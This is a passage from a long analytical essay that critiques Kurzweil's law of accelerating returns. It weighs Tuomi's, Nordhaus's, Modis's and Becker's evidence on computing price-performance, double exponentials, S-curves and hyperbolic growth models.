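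Some of the jumps in these transistor counts had little to do with better processors. In June 1998 Intel introduced a Celeron chip with 7.5 million transistors. A few months later it sold a version with 19 million, because it had moved fast memory onto the processor chip.

Tuomi also showed that a chip's date can vary widely depending on the criterion. One can place the 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, when it became available, or around 1983, judging by the number shipped. Someone who can shift points by seven years can easily make an irregular trend look straight.

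For prices, Tuomi relied on economists who adjust for quality, so that a computer with twice the memory at the same price counts as a price cut. In studies available around 1990, the estimated annual fall was 20 to 30 percent. He concluded that the price of computing had halved every 32 to 45 months, not every 18 months as people usually said.

In *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), Tuomi found that Kurzweil's data placed the Analytical Engine about half a century too late. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed this programmable computer in the nineteenth century but never built it, so its speed and price are only estimates. Tuomi also objected that Kurzweil used theoretical speeds for early machines, and he questioned the $3 million price for the IBM 7090, a transistor computer of about 1960, because the computer historian Paul Ceruzzi gives $1.6 million to $2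 million.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003). He argued that removing the disputed data points barely changes the trend, that Tuomi's own figures show exponential growth, and that Tuomi had miscalculated some of the doubling times.

He is right about the calculation. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. Tuomi's figures of 45 and 32 months are how long something growing by 20 or 30 percent a year takes to double. With the correction, the halving time at the faster rate is close to two years, which is still longer than 18 months.

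Kurzweil is also right that a steady percentage fall is exponential by definition. But Rieber points out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Kurzweil and Tuomi used "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant a strict mathematical curve with a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil meant something much looser. Kurzweil accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress in information technology is "flat (i.e., linear)", which Tuomi had not claimed.

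To show that the growth was real, Kurzweil compared a quarter-MIPS computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. If the first machine cost $3 million, price-performance rose six million times in 36 years, doubling about every 19 months. Kurzweil's memory for prices is not very reliable. In a Computer History Museum (2013) interview, he said the IBM 7094, a successor to the 7090, cost tens of millions of dollars. If the MIT machine cost $30 million, the doubling time falls to 17 months. A tenfold error in one price therefore changes the result by only two or three months, which supports his claim that the disputed points hardly matter. The example also shows that price-performance can't have doubled yearly, on average, over the whole period since the 1960s, although adjusting for inflation would shorten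 both doubling times a little.

The three errors Tuomi found in the chart would not have consistently helped Kurzweil. If the 7090 cost about half of what Kurzweil assumed, its point should be up to one doubling higher, which makes later growth slightly slower. Theoretical speeds overstate the performance of early machines, so correcting them would make growth since then faster. Moving the Analytical Engine, at the bottom left of the chart, back to Babbage's time would make the long-run trend shallower but bend it more sharply upwards, as a double exponential requires. The errors look more like carelessness than selection, and none would change the forecast much.

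### How much the measure matters

Tuomi's argument about measures is stronger. Not all of his examples count against Kurzweil, since a transistor count doesn't measure price, and a chip can get cheaper while its number of transistors stays the same. His evidence on prices is closer to what Kurzweil measured. Tuomi cites Berndt and colleagues, who estimated that the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers fell by about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. At those rates, prices halved every 42, 20 and 16 months, so the estimates Tuomi cites show the kind of acceleration Kurzweil described.

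But Tuomi also cites Pakes, who estimated that prices fell about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, which means they halved every 45 months. For almost the same years, the choice of statistical method makes the halving time nearly three times as long, a far larger effect than any correction to the price of the IBM 7090 could have.

Nordhaus gives two reasons why price indexes usually fall more slowly than the cost of calculation. The first is that official statisticians work from the prices of a computer's parts and features, and the indexes in use when he wrote included no measure of performance. The second is that buyers also pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005 a Dell computer cost $809, and the processor accounted for $218 of that. Nordhaus thinks the second reason matters more. But in his own example, excluding the other parts would only raise the annual price fall over four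 decades from 45 to 48 percent, so the first reason must explain more of the gap than he suggests.

In *The Pessimist*, the economist Arnold Kling read Tuomi's data as showing a doubling perhaps every three years, and he thought this mattered for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 years if price-performance doubles every year and about 60 if it doubles every three years. Kurzweil can fairly answer that price indexes for whole computers measure the wrong thing, because they include disk drives and keyboards, while his forecasts depend on calculations. That answer holds only if "calculations per second" means the same thing for the earliest machines on his chart as for the latest.

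### Nordhaus and the break around 1945

Nordhaus addressed this problem with a much larger collection of 253 devices. He set one unit of computing power equal to that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He measured early machines mostly by how long they took to add, computers from the Second World War to about 1975 by a formula that also covers memory and the time for input and output, and later ones by sets of test programs. He then linked these measures into one series.

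He found that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure. His detailed results for 1850 to 2006 give a slightly narrower range, from about 2 trillion for speed alone to 73 trillion for cost relative to wages. The inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of 7 trillion.

He also found that almost all the improvement came after about 1944. The table shows his fitted rates as doubling times, calculated by dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the annual logarithmic rate.

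| Period | Fall in the cost of computing, percent a year (logarithmic) | Time for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | more than a century |
| 1945 to 1955 | 45.1 | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 42.5 | 20 months |
| 1965 to 1975 | 36.3 | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 21.6 | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 74.3 | 11 months |
| From 1995 | 60.8 | 14 months |

These figures support Kurzweil on two points. Fast improvement began with vacuum tubes, long before Moore wrote about chips in 1965, and by the end of the century price-performance was doubling about once a year. Nordhaus's data end in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that costs kept falling rapidly, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

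The two accounts conflict over the years before the war. Nordhaus's estimated rate of improvement before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even the upper end of its margin of error implies a doubling time of about 27 years, compared with Kurzweil's three. Nordhaus's fitted rates imply that price-performance improved about twelvefold from 1910 to 1950, while Kurzweil's imply that it improved ten-thousandfold. The difference probably arises partly because Nordhaus counts operating expenses as well as the purchase price, and partly because the two men compared different machines.

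The five paradigms also did not follow one another as neatly as a succession of S-curves suggests. In Nordhaus's data, relay machines appear only from 1939 to 1944, while electromechanical ones continue until 1950 and vacuum tubes begin in 1942. He attributes the gains in the three decades before his paper to a single line of Intel microprocessors and a basic design from 1946. Measured in tenfold steps, about half of the total improvement came after the 1970s. A chart of this kind is therefore better evidence about growth within one paradigm than about what happens when a paradigm runs out.

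### How one break and a smooth bend can both fit

Kurzweil sees one smoothly steepening curve where Nordhaus sees a nearly flat line that suddenly turns upwards. The two shapes are harder to tell apart than they sound. Take a quantity that follows a perfect double exponential, with a growth rate that itself doubles every 25 years, and let it double 40 times in a century. It goes through

0, 2.7, 8, 18.7 and 40 doublings

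by years 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, for a total rise of about a trillion times. Now draw two straight lines on the logarithmic chart that meet in year 66, with doubling times of 4.7 years before it and 1.3 years after it. If one places the lines well, they stay within a factor of three of the smooth curve for the whole century. Nordhaus reports that estimates of how well early machines performed differ by up to the same factor. With errors that large and few early machines, a chart alone may not show which shape is right.

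Averaging over long periods further hides the difference. Kurzweil's first doubling time covers 1910 to 1950, so it combines the decades of mechanical calculators with the first years of electronic computers. If nearly all the progress came after 1940, a forty-year average would still make growth look steady throughout.

Nordhaus's growth rates for individual decades are more informative, and they do not rise smoothly. On a double exponential, each decade should bring faster growth than the one before, but the fitted rate fell for three decades after 1955, jumped after 1985 and then fell again. The statistical evidence is clear for the increases in 1945 and 1985 but weaker for the declines, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Two sudden accelerations describe his results better than a steadily rising growth rate. If Kurzweil treated the slow decades as noise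 around a rising trend, that trend would depend heavily on the years before 1945, where the data are worst.

### How independent the datasets are

If Kurzweil and Nordhaus had taken their figures from the same place, their agreement on post-war growth would mean little. Some overlap is inevitable, because any history of computing will include ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, and the IBM 360. But Nordhaus has more than five times as many devices as Kurzweil, so even if he had included all 49 of Kurzweil's machines, four-fifths of his devices would not be on Kurzweil's list.

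Nordhaus's sources for the years after 1945 are also good. They include US Army manuals that describe the performance of computers from ENIAC onwards, Kenneth Knight's studies from the 1960s, and a compilation by John McCallum that runs to 2003. So his work supports the claim that price-performance has grown exponentially since the war.

The earlier period is less secure. With the help of Eric Weese at Yale, Nordhaus collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. For part of his work on early machines he relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had drawn a century-long chart of computing before Kurzweil did, in *Mind Children* (1988). Nordhaus took some of his estimates of manual calculation from Moravec, along with this formula for computing power:

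(6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8).

The numerator measures how much information one operation handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming that machines add seven times as often as they multiply. If two researchers both take a machine's speed from Moravec, or apply his formula to the same specifications, they have only one independent estimate of it. But Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree most about the years in which shared sources would matter most, so whatever sources they share did not lead them to the same result.

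Nordhaus also tested whether linking so many different measures had distorted his series. The economist Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer perform 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, which took 60 and 315 seconds. Moravec's formula then put the computer's performance at 470 billion times that of a human calculator, and Nordhaus's linked index put it at 410 billion times. The two figures are close for a comparison over such a range, but the test covered only arithmetic, not the other jobs people now use computers for.

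### Choosing which technologies to chart

Even a perfect series for computers would not show that technology in general follows the law of accelerating returns. For that, Kurzweil relies on his charts of other technologies. In 2002 he added the speed and resolution of brain scanning to these, and said that miniaturisation shrank each linear dimension by a factor of 5.6 per decade. Each dimension therefore halved every four years, a much slower pace than he reports for computing.

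The charts also record different kinds of quantity. The cost of sequencing DNA and the price of memory measure how well a technology works for the money. The number of internet hosts measures how widely people have adopted a technology. Adoption has to slow once most potential users are connected, so the fast growth in hosts during the 1990s also fits an S-curve. In 2002 Kurzweil called longevity "another one of those exponential trends", but he gave three rough rates, one each for the eighteenth century, the nineteenth century and the present, and almost any rising curve could pass through three such figures.

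Rieber collected data series that were exponential at first and then departed from the trend. The capacity of DRAM, the common type of memory chip, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled once. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard-drive storage became exponentially cheaper for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat in the following years.

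Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, is an awkward case for Kurzweil because he charted it himself in *The Singularity Is Near*, using a 2002 industry projection to extend the line to 2016. Its exponential growth had already ended in 2004, a year before the book came out. He could fairly defend price-performance as the measure to watch, because chip makers then put several processors on one chip and calculations per dollar kept rising. But the end of exponential growth in clock speed conflicts with his statement in the same book that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially.

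A wider sample partly supports Kurzweil. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They tested several formulas by fitting each to the earlier part of a series and forecasting the rest. A formula in which cost falls exponentially with time did almost as well as the best one, in which cost depends on how much manufacturers have produced so far. This result is better evidence that exponential improvement is common than Kurzweil's own charts are, because the researchers were not trying to prove a Singularity.

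The sample still favours success, because a technology that failed early leaves no long record of prices and production. Exponential improvement can also be slow. A cost that falls exponentially by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to halve, which is too slow to transform human life by 2045. The results from Nagy and colleagues support steady exponential improvement in many industries, each at its own rate, but Kurzweil's law also requires those rates to rise.

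By contrast, Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore's law" with "Moore" spelled backwards. DNA sequencing became far cheaper during part of the same period, so a chart of biomedical progress can show improvement or decline depending on whether it tracks the cost of sequencing or the cost of new drugs.

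Kurzweil might answer that his claim doesn't cover drug discovery because it has not yet become an information technology. Rieber quotes a broader definition from *Abundance*, which considers almost every part of medicine an information technology and therefore on an exponential path. Drug discovery is a counterexample under that definition. If a narrower definition excludes it, the claim needs a way to identify information technologies that doesn't depend on how fast they improve. Otherwise, no declining series could count against it.

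## Which curve to fit and how far to extend it

A simple exponential and a double exponential can both closely fit Kurzweil's data on computers from 1900 to 2000, yet by 2050 they can differ by a factor of hundreds of billions. His forecasts therefore depend even more on the choice of curve than on the choice of machines. He supports the double exponential with a small mathematical model of how knowledge grows and a formula he fitted to the data.

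### A model of growing knowledge

Kurzweil sets out the model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. V stands for computing power per unit cost, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. He makes two assumptions:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Putting the first equation into the second gives

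dW/dt = c1·c2·W.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t), where W0 is the initial knowledge. Computing power grows at the same rate. If c1·c2 is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years.

To get a double exponential, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computation, N, and assumes that these also grow exponentially, as c3·e^(c4·t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources and computing power together:

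dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W.

Everything in front of the W is the growth rate, and it now rises exponentially too. The solution is

W = W0·exp((c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)).

Kurzweil had drawn the same conclusion in 2001 from a formula that does not support it. The exponent in that formula grows with the square of time, so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. In the 2005 appendix, he corrected the algebra but kept the curve he had fitted to the computer data, including its constants. He evidently fitted the curve first and developed the model later to explain it.

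### Why his curve never reaches infinity

A small change to the model makes knowledge reach infinity in a finite time. If knowledge, W, grows in proportion to its own square, so that dW/dt = W², and starts from 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it has no finite value at t = 1. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, also occurs when dW/dt = W^a for any a greater than 1, and a larger a brings the date closer.

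Kurzweil works through these equations in the appendix and rejects them for two reasons. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy seem finite, and he thinks the data match a double exponential. The first reason rules out only growth that actually reaches infinity. Growth could still follow a hyperbola for a long time and then fall away from it, just as an exponential can turn into an S-curve.

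He also derives double-exponential growth from an analogy with computer networks. Bob Metcalfe proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the internet does not become twice as useful to him when it doubles in size. He prefers n·log(n). Applied to knowledge (W), his rule gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution is a double exponential. Metcalfe's rule would give dW/dt = W², which makes W infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil doesn't measure how much new knowledge about computers depends on old knowledge, so in this derivation his choice between finite and infinite growth is based on a guess about networks.

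Kurzweil calls his assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c1·W) conservative, because innovations usually multiply each other's effects. For example, if a better chip-wiring method and a faster algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it. If every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by some factor C, then V is proportional to C^W. The appendix shows that under dW/dt = C^W, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C, whereas Kurzweil's assumption keeps growth finite.

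### The fitted formula

For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, Kurzweil gives

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, so S is 10^−5, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 20.4 − 11, so S is 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, consistent with the doubling times he reported for the machines themselves.

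The formula has three constants. Two are enough to make it pass through the values for 1900 and 2000, and the third determines how much the curve bends between them. Only the bend varies in the table. The first column gives the constant subtracted at the end of the exponent, and the other two are adjusted to keep the values for 1900 and 2000 fixed.

| Number subtracted | S in 1950 | Doubling time in 2000 | S in 2050 |
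|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.0 years | 10^33.9 |
| 11 (Kurzweil) | 1.2 | 1.2 years | 10^26.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 years | 10^21.2 |
| Simple exponential | 160 | 2.1 years | 10^16.6 |

Changing 11 to 20 raises the value for 1950 by a factor of less than nine but lowers the value for 2050 by a factor of more than 100,000. Nordhaus found a more than ninefold gap between a supercomputer and a personal computer of about the same date. Replacing a few mid-century machines with others could therefore change the forecast for 2050 by several powers of ten, even if both ends of the chart stayed the same.

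Kurzweil also changed the unit of calculation at the point where the historical record ends. He noted in 2001 that his values from 2000 on assume the calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones. He estimated that this makes a difference of about six years. That is small over a century, but the projection is not strictly an extension of the record, because it counts a cheaper kind of calculation.

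The formula also conflicts with the model that is supposed to explain it. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending on computation. In the formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year, so spending should have risen by 1.2 percent a year too. At that rate, the appendix's figure of about a trillion dollars a year in 2005 implies some $280 billion in 1900, when the machines on the chart were calculators and census tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far faster, so each extra dollar did much less to speed up progress than Kurzweil's equations assume.

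### The research effort behind Moore's law

Economists measured this shortfall for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the doubling time hardly changed, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate must have fallen about 18-fold.

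The science writer Adam Becker uses this result against Kurzweil in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gives the period as 1971 to 2014, when the number of transistors on a chip rose by a factor of about two million, doubling roughly every two years. In Kurzweil's model, multiplying the resources by 18 multiplies the growth rate by 18, so the doubling time should have fallen from two years to about 40 days.

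Becker concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns, not accelerating ones, which is true of the return on each researcher. Kurzweil could answer that his law allows for growing resources, and that chips did improve exponentially, however much effort that took. But he uses the growth in resources to explain why the exponential rate itself rises. If it took 18 times the effort just to keep the rate constant, the added effort can't also have raised the rate. Chip density is a narrower measure than price-performance, and Nordhaus did find that price-performance sped up after 1985, so the acceleration may be real, but it needs a different explanation.

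The model leaves out the increasing difficulty of the problems. There were many more chip designers in 2014 than in 1971, and they had far better computers, but they still took two years to double the density. The problems had apparently become harder about as fast as the tools improved and the teams grew. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, told Becker that Kurzweil's law is perhaps too simple because complexity also increases exponentially as technology advances.

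An 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years is about 7 percent a year. At that pace, keeping the two-year doubling going from 2014 to 2045 would take a further eightfold increase. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to sustain constant growth in income per person. Becker thinks such increases can't last. Kurzweil expects machines to take over the research, and in 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than a human and thinking a thousand times faster. If they existed, the supply of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people. But until machines can do much of the research, people have to supply the extra effort needed to sustain his trend.

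### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil reprinted, thinks both kinds of exponential are mistaken. In nature, Modis argues, growth follows an S-curve, because its rate is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there are enough rabbits to breed and enough grass to feed them, and more slowly as the grass runs short. The equation is

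X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0))),

where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is practically the same as the exponential M·e^(a(t − t0)).

When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential has reached p/(1 − p) of that ceiling, so the S-curve is lower by the fraction p. At 13 percent of the ceiling, the S-curve is 13 percent below the exponential. Modis describes the same gap as the exponential being 15 percent above the S-curve, and he believes most people would agree that nobody could confuse the two from then on.

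That may be true for clean data on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic chart a 15 percent gap is 0.06 of a tenfold step. Kurzweil's formula rises by 14.4 such steps in the twentieth century, so on a chart 20 centimetres tall the gap would be less than a millimetre. At half the ceiling, where the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve, the gap would be about four millimetres, which the scatter among the machines could easily hide. A computing trend could therefore be one doubling from its ceiling and still look exponential.

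Modis would find the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the data, but the result depends heavily on the period covered. When he fitted world population from 1900 to 2009, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people, close to what demographers expect. When he fitted it from the year 0 to 2000, he got 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700. He estimates the uncertainty at up to 75 percent either way, but even the bottom of that range is more than 400 billion. The longer record gives the worse answer here because growth in earlier centuries showed no sign of the later slowdown.

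### What a good fit proves

Kurzweil prints R² on his charts as evidence that exponentials fit his data. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. In his review of *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis objected that a steep line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, although neither describes the other well. His example is a little unfair, since fitting a line to data also fits its slope, but he is right that a high R² proves little.

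Suppose price-performance had followed Kurzweil's formula exactly throughout the twentieth century. A straight line fitted to its logarithm would be the wrong curve, but it would still have an R² of 0.976, because almost any rising curve has a high R² when fitted to a series that rises this much. The line would typically miss the true value by a factor of about four, which is unremarkable for old computers. Extended to 2050, the line would reach 10^14.8 cps per $1,000, while the formula reaches 10^26.6.

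Modis prefers the chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, weighted by the expected errors. A lower value means a better fit. For inflation-adjusted US GDP, which Kurzweil had treated as exponential, Modis obtained 1,112 with an S-curve and 3,250 with an exponential. He concluded that the economy had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that growth would gradually slow from 2013.

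An S-curve always fits a series at least as well as an exponential, because it has one more adjustable constant, the ceiling, and with a high enough ceiling the two curves are indistinguishable. A double exponential has the same advantage over a simple one. A fairer test would fit each curve to the first part of a series and see which best predicts the rest, as Nagy and colleagues did for their 62 technologies.

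Modis also has an explanation for the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart. He notes that Kurzweil gets a double exponential only when he divides performance by price, and argues that each follows its own S-curve, one rising and one falling. If performance grows at a steady rate while prices stay level, and prices then start to fall at a steady rate, calculations per dollar will grow faster after the change than before it. The logarithmic chart will bend upwards during the transition and then straighten out, so extending the bend would give far too high a forecast. Whether this happened can't be determined from the ratio alone, but it could be checked by fitting performance and price separately.

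### No knee in the curve

An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth starts to look explosive, though Kurzweil writes that many technologies are approaching one. Moving the curve forward by one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the scale of the vertical axis, so every part of the curve has the same shape. Where the knee appears to be depends on the scale of the chart.

In the Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called the Singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back over exponential growth. Seen from any date, an exponential looks flat in the past and nearly vertical just ahead. The essay includes drawings by Philip Winston in which the curve seems to go vertical in 30 years. When Winston extends the same curve by another ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and a new steep part appears at the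 edge. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and still considered the Singularity an illusion.

Kurzweil's favourite illustration, a story about the inventor of chess, has the same problem. The inventor asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The first half of the board takes about one large field's worth of rice, and the second half ruins the emperor. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War and concluded in 2001 that we had reached the second half of the board. But nobody knows how many doublings there will be in total, as we do with the 64 squares of a chessboard, so the 33rd doubling is no more of a turning point than the 23rd.

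In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) said he had never meant that the Singularity was a point of infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which people outside have difficulty seeing past. This answers the complaint about infinity but not the one about dates. If the horizon is just the distance at which we can no longer foresee events, it may move ahead of us as we approach it, which is more or less what Kelly claims.

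A double exponential is not quite as uniform as a simple one because its doubling time shrinks, so someone could date the Singularity to when the doubling time falls below some limit. But nothing in Kurzweil's formula singles out 2045. Its doubling time is 14 months in 2000, 8 months in 2045, and one month only around 2218. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to the date for human-level intelligence, because Kurzweil gets that date by comparing the curve with an estimate of the brain's capacity, which doesn't depend on how the chart is drawn.

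Modis agrees that an exponential has no knee, but he uses the word for the stage at which growth begins to seriously affect society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he puts this stage at between 10 and 13 percent of a trend's ceiling. The upper limit is where he thinks the S-curve visibly departs from the exponential. The lower limit comes from an analogy with a tree seedling, which rabbits can still eat while it is less than a tenth of its final height. If technology is at the knee today, as Kurzweil believes, it has only a seven- to tenfold increase ahead of it, which is far too little for a Singularity.

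The argument fails for computing. Kurzweil compared his computer at MIT with a later one and found that price-performance rose about six million times between 1967 and 2003. Price-performance in 1967 was therefore less than a millionth of any ceiling, yet computers had already helped to launch rockets into space. The upper limit also fails, because it marks where a slowdown should become noticeable on an ordinary chart, and a trend with no visible slowdown may be at 10 percent of its ceiling or at a billionth. Modis was less exact in his earlier review, where three examples put the knee anywhere from 3 to 28 percent.

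### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil responds to arguments about ceilings by saying that one paradigm takes over from another. He compares the usual objection to the case of rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grow exponentially until food and space run out. He argues that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, since each stage supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep offering new possibilities. By 2001, he had counted at least four successful transitions between paradigms in computing.

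A series of S-curves could continue an exponential, but only if the timing is right. If each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold and lasts 20 years, the overall doubling time is two years. If the next one brings another thousandfold gain but takes 40 years, the doubling time rises to four. A double exponential is more demanding because each new paradigm must bring faster growth than the last.

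A series of S-curves can also add up to a larger S-curve. Modis gives two examples: the stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and railways spread through Italy in three waves. When he breaks a large S-curve into small ones, the small ones get longer and bigger until the middle, then shorter and smaller. In such a series, shortening cycles mean that the ceiling is close. Kurzweil, however, sees the shortening time between paradigms as a sign of acceleration. Finding out who is right about a given technology would require measuring how much each new paradigm adds as well as how soon it arrives.

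Modis also expects periods of slow growth between the small curves, about as long as the periods of fast growth. The record of computing gives this only limited support. The slow decade that Nordhaus found, from 1975 to 1985, fell in the middle of the integrated-circuit era rather than between two paradigms.

Becker calls the stacked S-curves a mixture of cherry-picking and wishful thinking. He complains that they leave out the abacus and thousands of years of other mechanical calculation, which followed no such trend, and that nothing guarantees a new technology will arrive when the curve requires one. His best counterexample is the top speed of human travel. For thousands of years, people could go no faster than a galloping horse, about 35 miles an hour. Steam trains matched that speed by 1830, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets then took over in turn until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816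 miles an hour in May 1969. Top speed had doubled about every 15 years through several changes of technology, but the Apollo 10 record still stood when Becker published his book in 2025.

Anyone who trusted the chain of paradigms in 1969 would have expected travel speeds of more than 300,000 miles an hour by 2025. Kurzweil could reply that travel is not an information technology. This reply has some merit, because moving a person faster takes more and more energy, while engineers have kept reducing the energy needed for a calculation. But in 2001 he said that the law applied to "all of technology", and a series of successful handovers from one paradigm to the next did not keep speeds from suddenly levelling off.

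Becker is less convincing when he argues that Kurzweil is wrong because every exponential ends. He points out that the lily pads in one of Kurzweil's illustrations stop growing when they have covered the pond. Kurzweil agrees that computing will reach a limit, but he thinks it lies beyond this century, and the fact that every exponential ends doesn't show that it will come sooner.

The claim about successive paradigms is hard to test, because supporters can decide afterwards what counts as a new one. In 2001 Kurzweil called it obvious that the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, and his candidates included carbon nanotubes, three-dimensional silicon chips, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. Becker reports that nanotube computing has not worked out and that quantum computers promise to speed up only certain tasks. Liu told Becker that manufacturers now stack transistors and chips,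 and that the number of transistors in a single package still doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil and a critic could disagree about whether this stacking is the sixth paradigm or the last stage of the fifth.

Liu also said that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. Since Kurzweil measures progress by price, this is a bigger problem for him than slower growth in transistor counts would be. But designers can still get more calculations out of each transistor, so the rising cost isn't decisive. A fair test would need a measure, a trend and a permitted shortfall, fixed in advance. For instance, if calculations per dollar stayed a hundred times below Kurzweil's formula for ten years, he would have to accept that the handover to the next paradigm had failed or come too late. Without such a limit, his supporters can always say that the next paradigm is merely late.

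### Curves that reach infinity

Some researchers have fitted the hyperbolas that Kurzweil rejects. The best-known case is a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They found that world population over the previous two thousand years had grown faster than any exponential, along a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". According to Becker, they meant the date as a joke and knew the trend would soon end.

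On a simple hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. In 1973, with 54 years left, this gives 1.9 percent, close to the actual rate of 2.0 percent. For 2023 it gives more than 25 percent, but the actual rate was 0.9 percent. Growth had peaked at 2.2 percent in 1963, three years after the paper came out. The population is now about eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to peak at around ten billion late this century.

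Modis attributes the slowdown in population growth mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children, and not to a shortage of food or room. He points out that only China imposed birth limits by law across a whole country. A curve fitted to the previous two thousand years could not have been used to predict this change, because few people had the choice for most of that time. The same could happen to computing if, say, buyers stopped wanting more of it. Modis expects this, and compares it to how people lost interest in ever thinner pocket calculators.

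In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve of the same family as von Foerster's to estimates of world output going back some twelve thousand years, allowing for random variation in growth. His median date for infinite output was 2047. This is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but von Foerster's curve also fitted its data well, and that did not make its forecast reliable.

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian of long-run trends, fitted a hyperbola to the milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he replaces the time between milestones with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and finds that it follows

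y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999. The equation gives about one major shift per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per hundred years around 1829. Korotayev is surprised that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential, when he had printed a drawing of a hyperbola a few pages later. The two main charts in *The Singularity Is Near* do have different mathematical forms, since the milestones follow a curve that reaches infinity and the computers, on Kurzweil's formula, follow one that never does.

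The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list-maker who habitually picks three events for every tenfold increase in age would get almost the same equation. That habit gives a rate of about 1.9 divided by the age of the event, and Korotayev's equation differs mainly in counting back from 2029 instead of from the date of the list.

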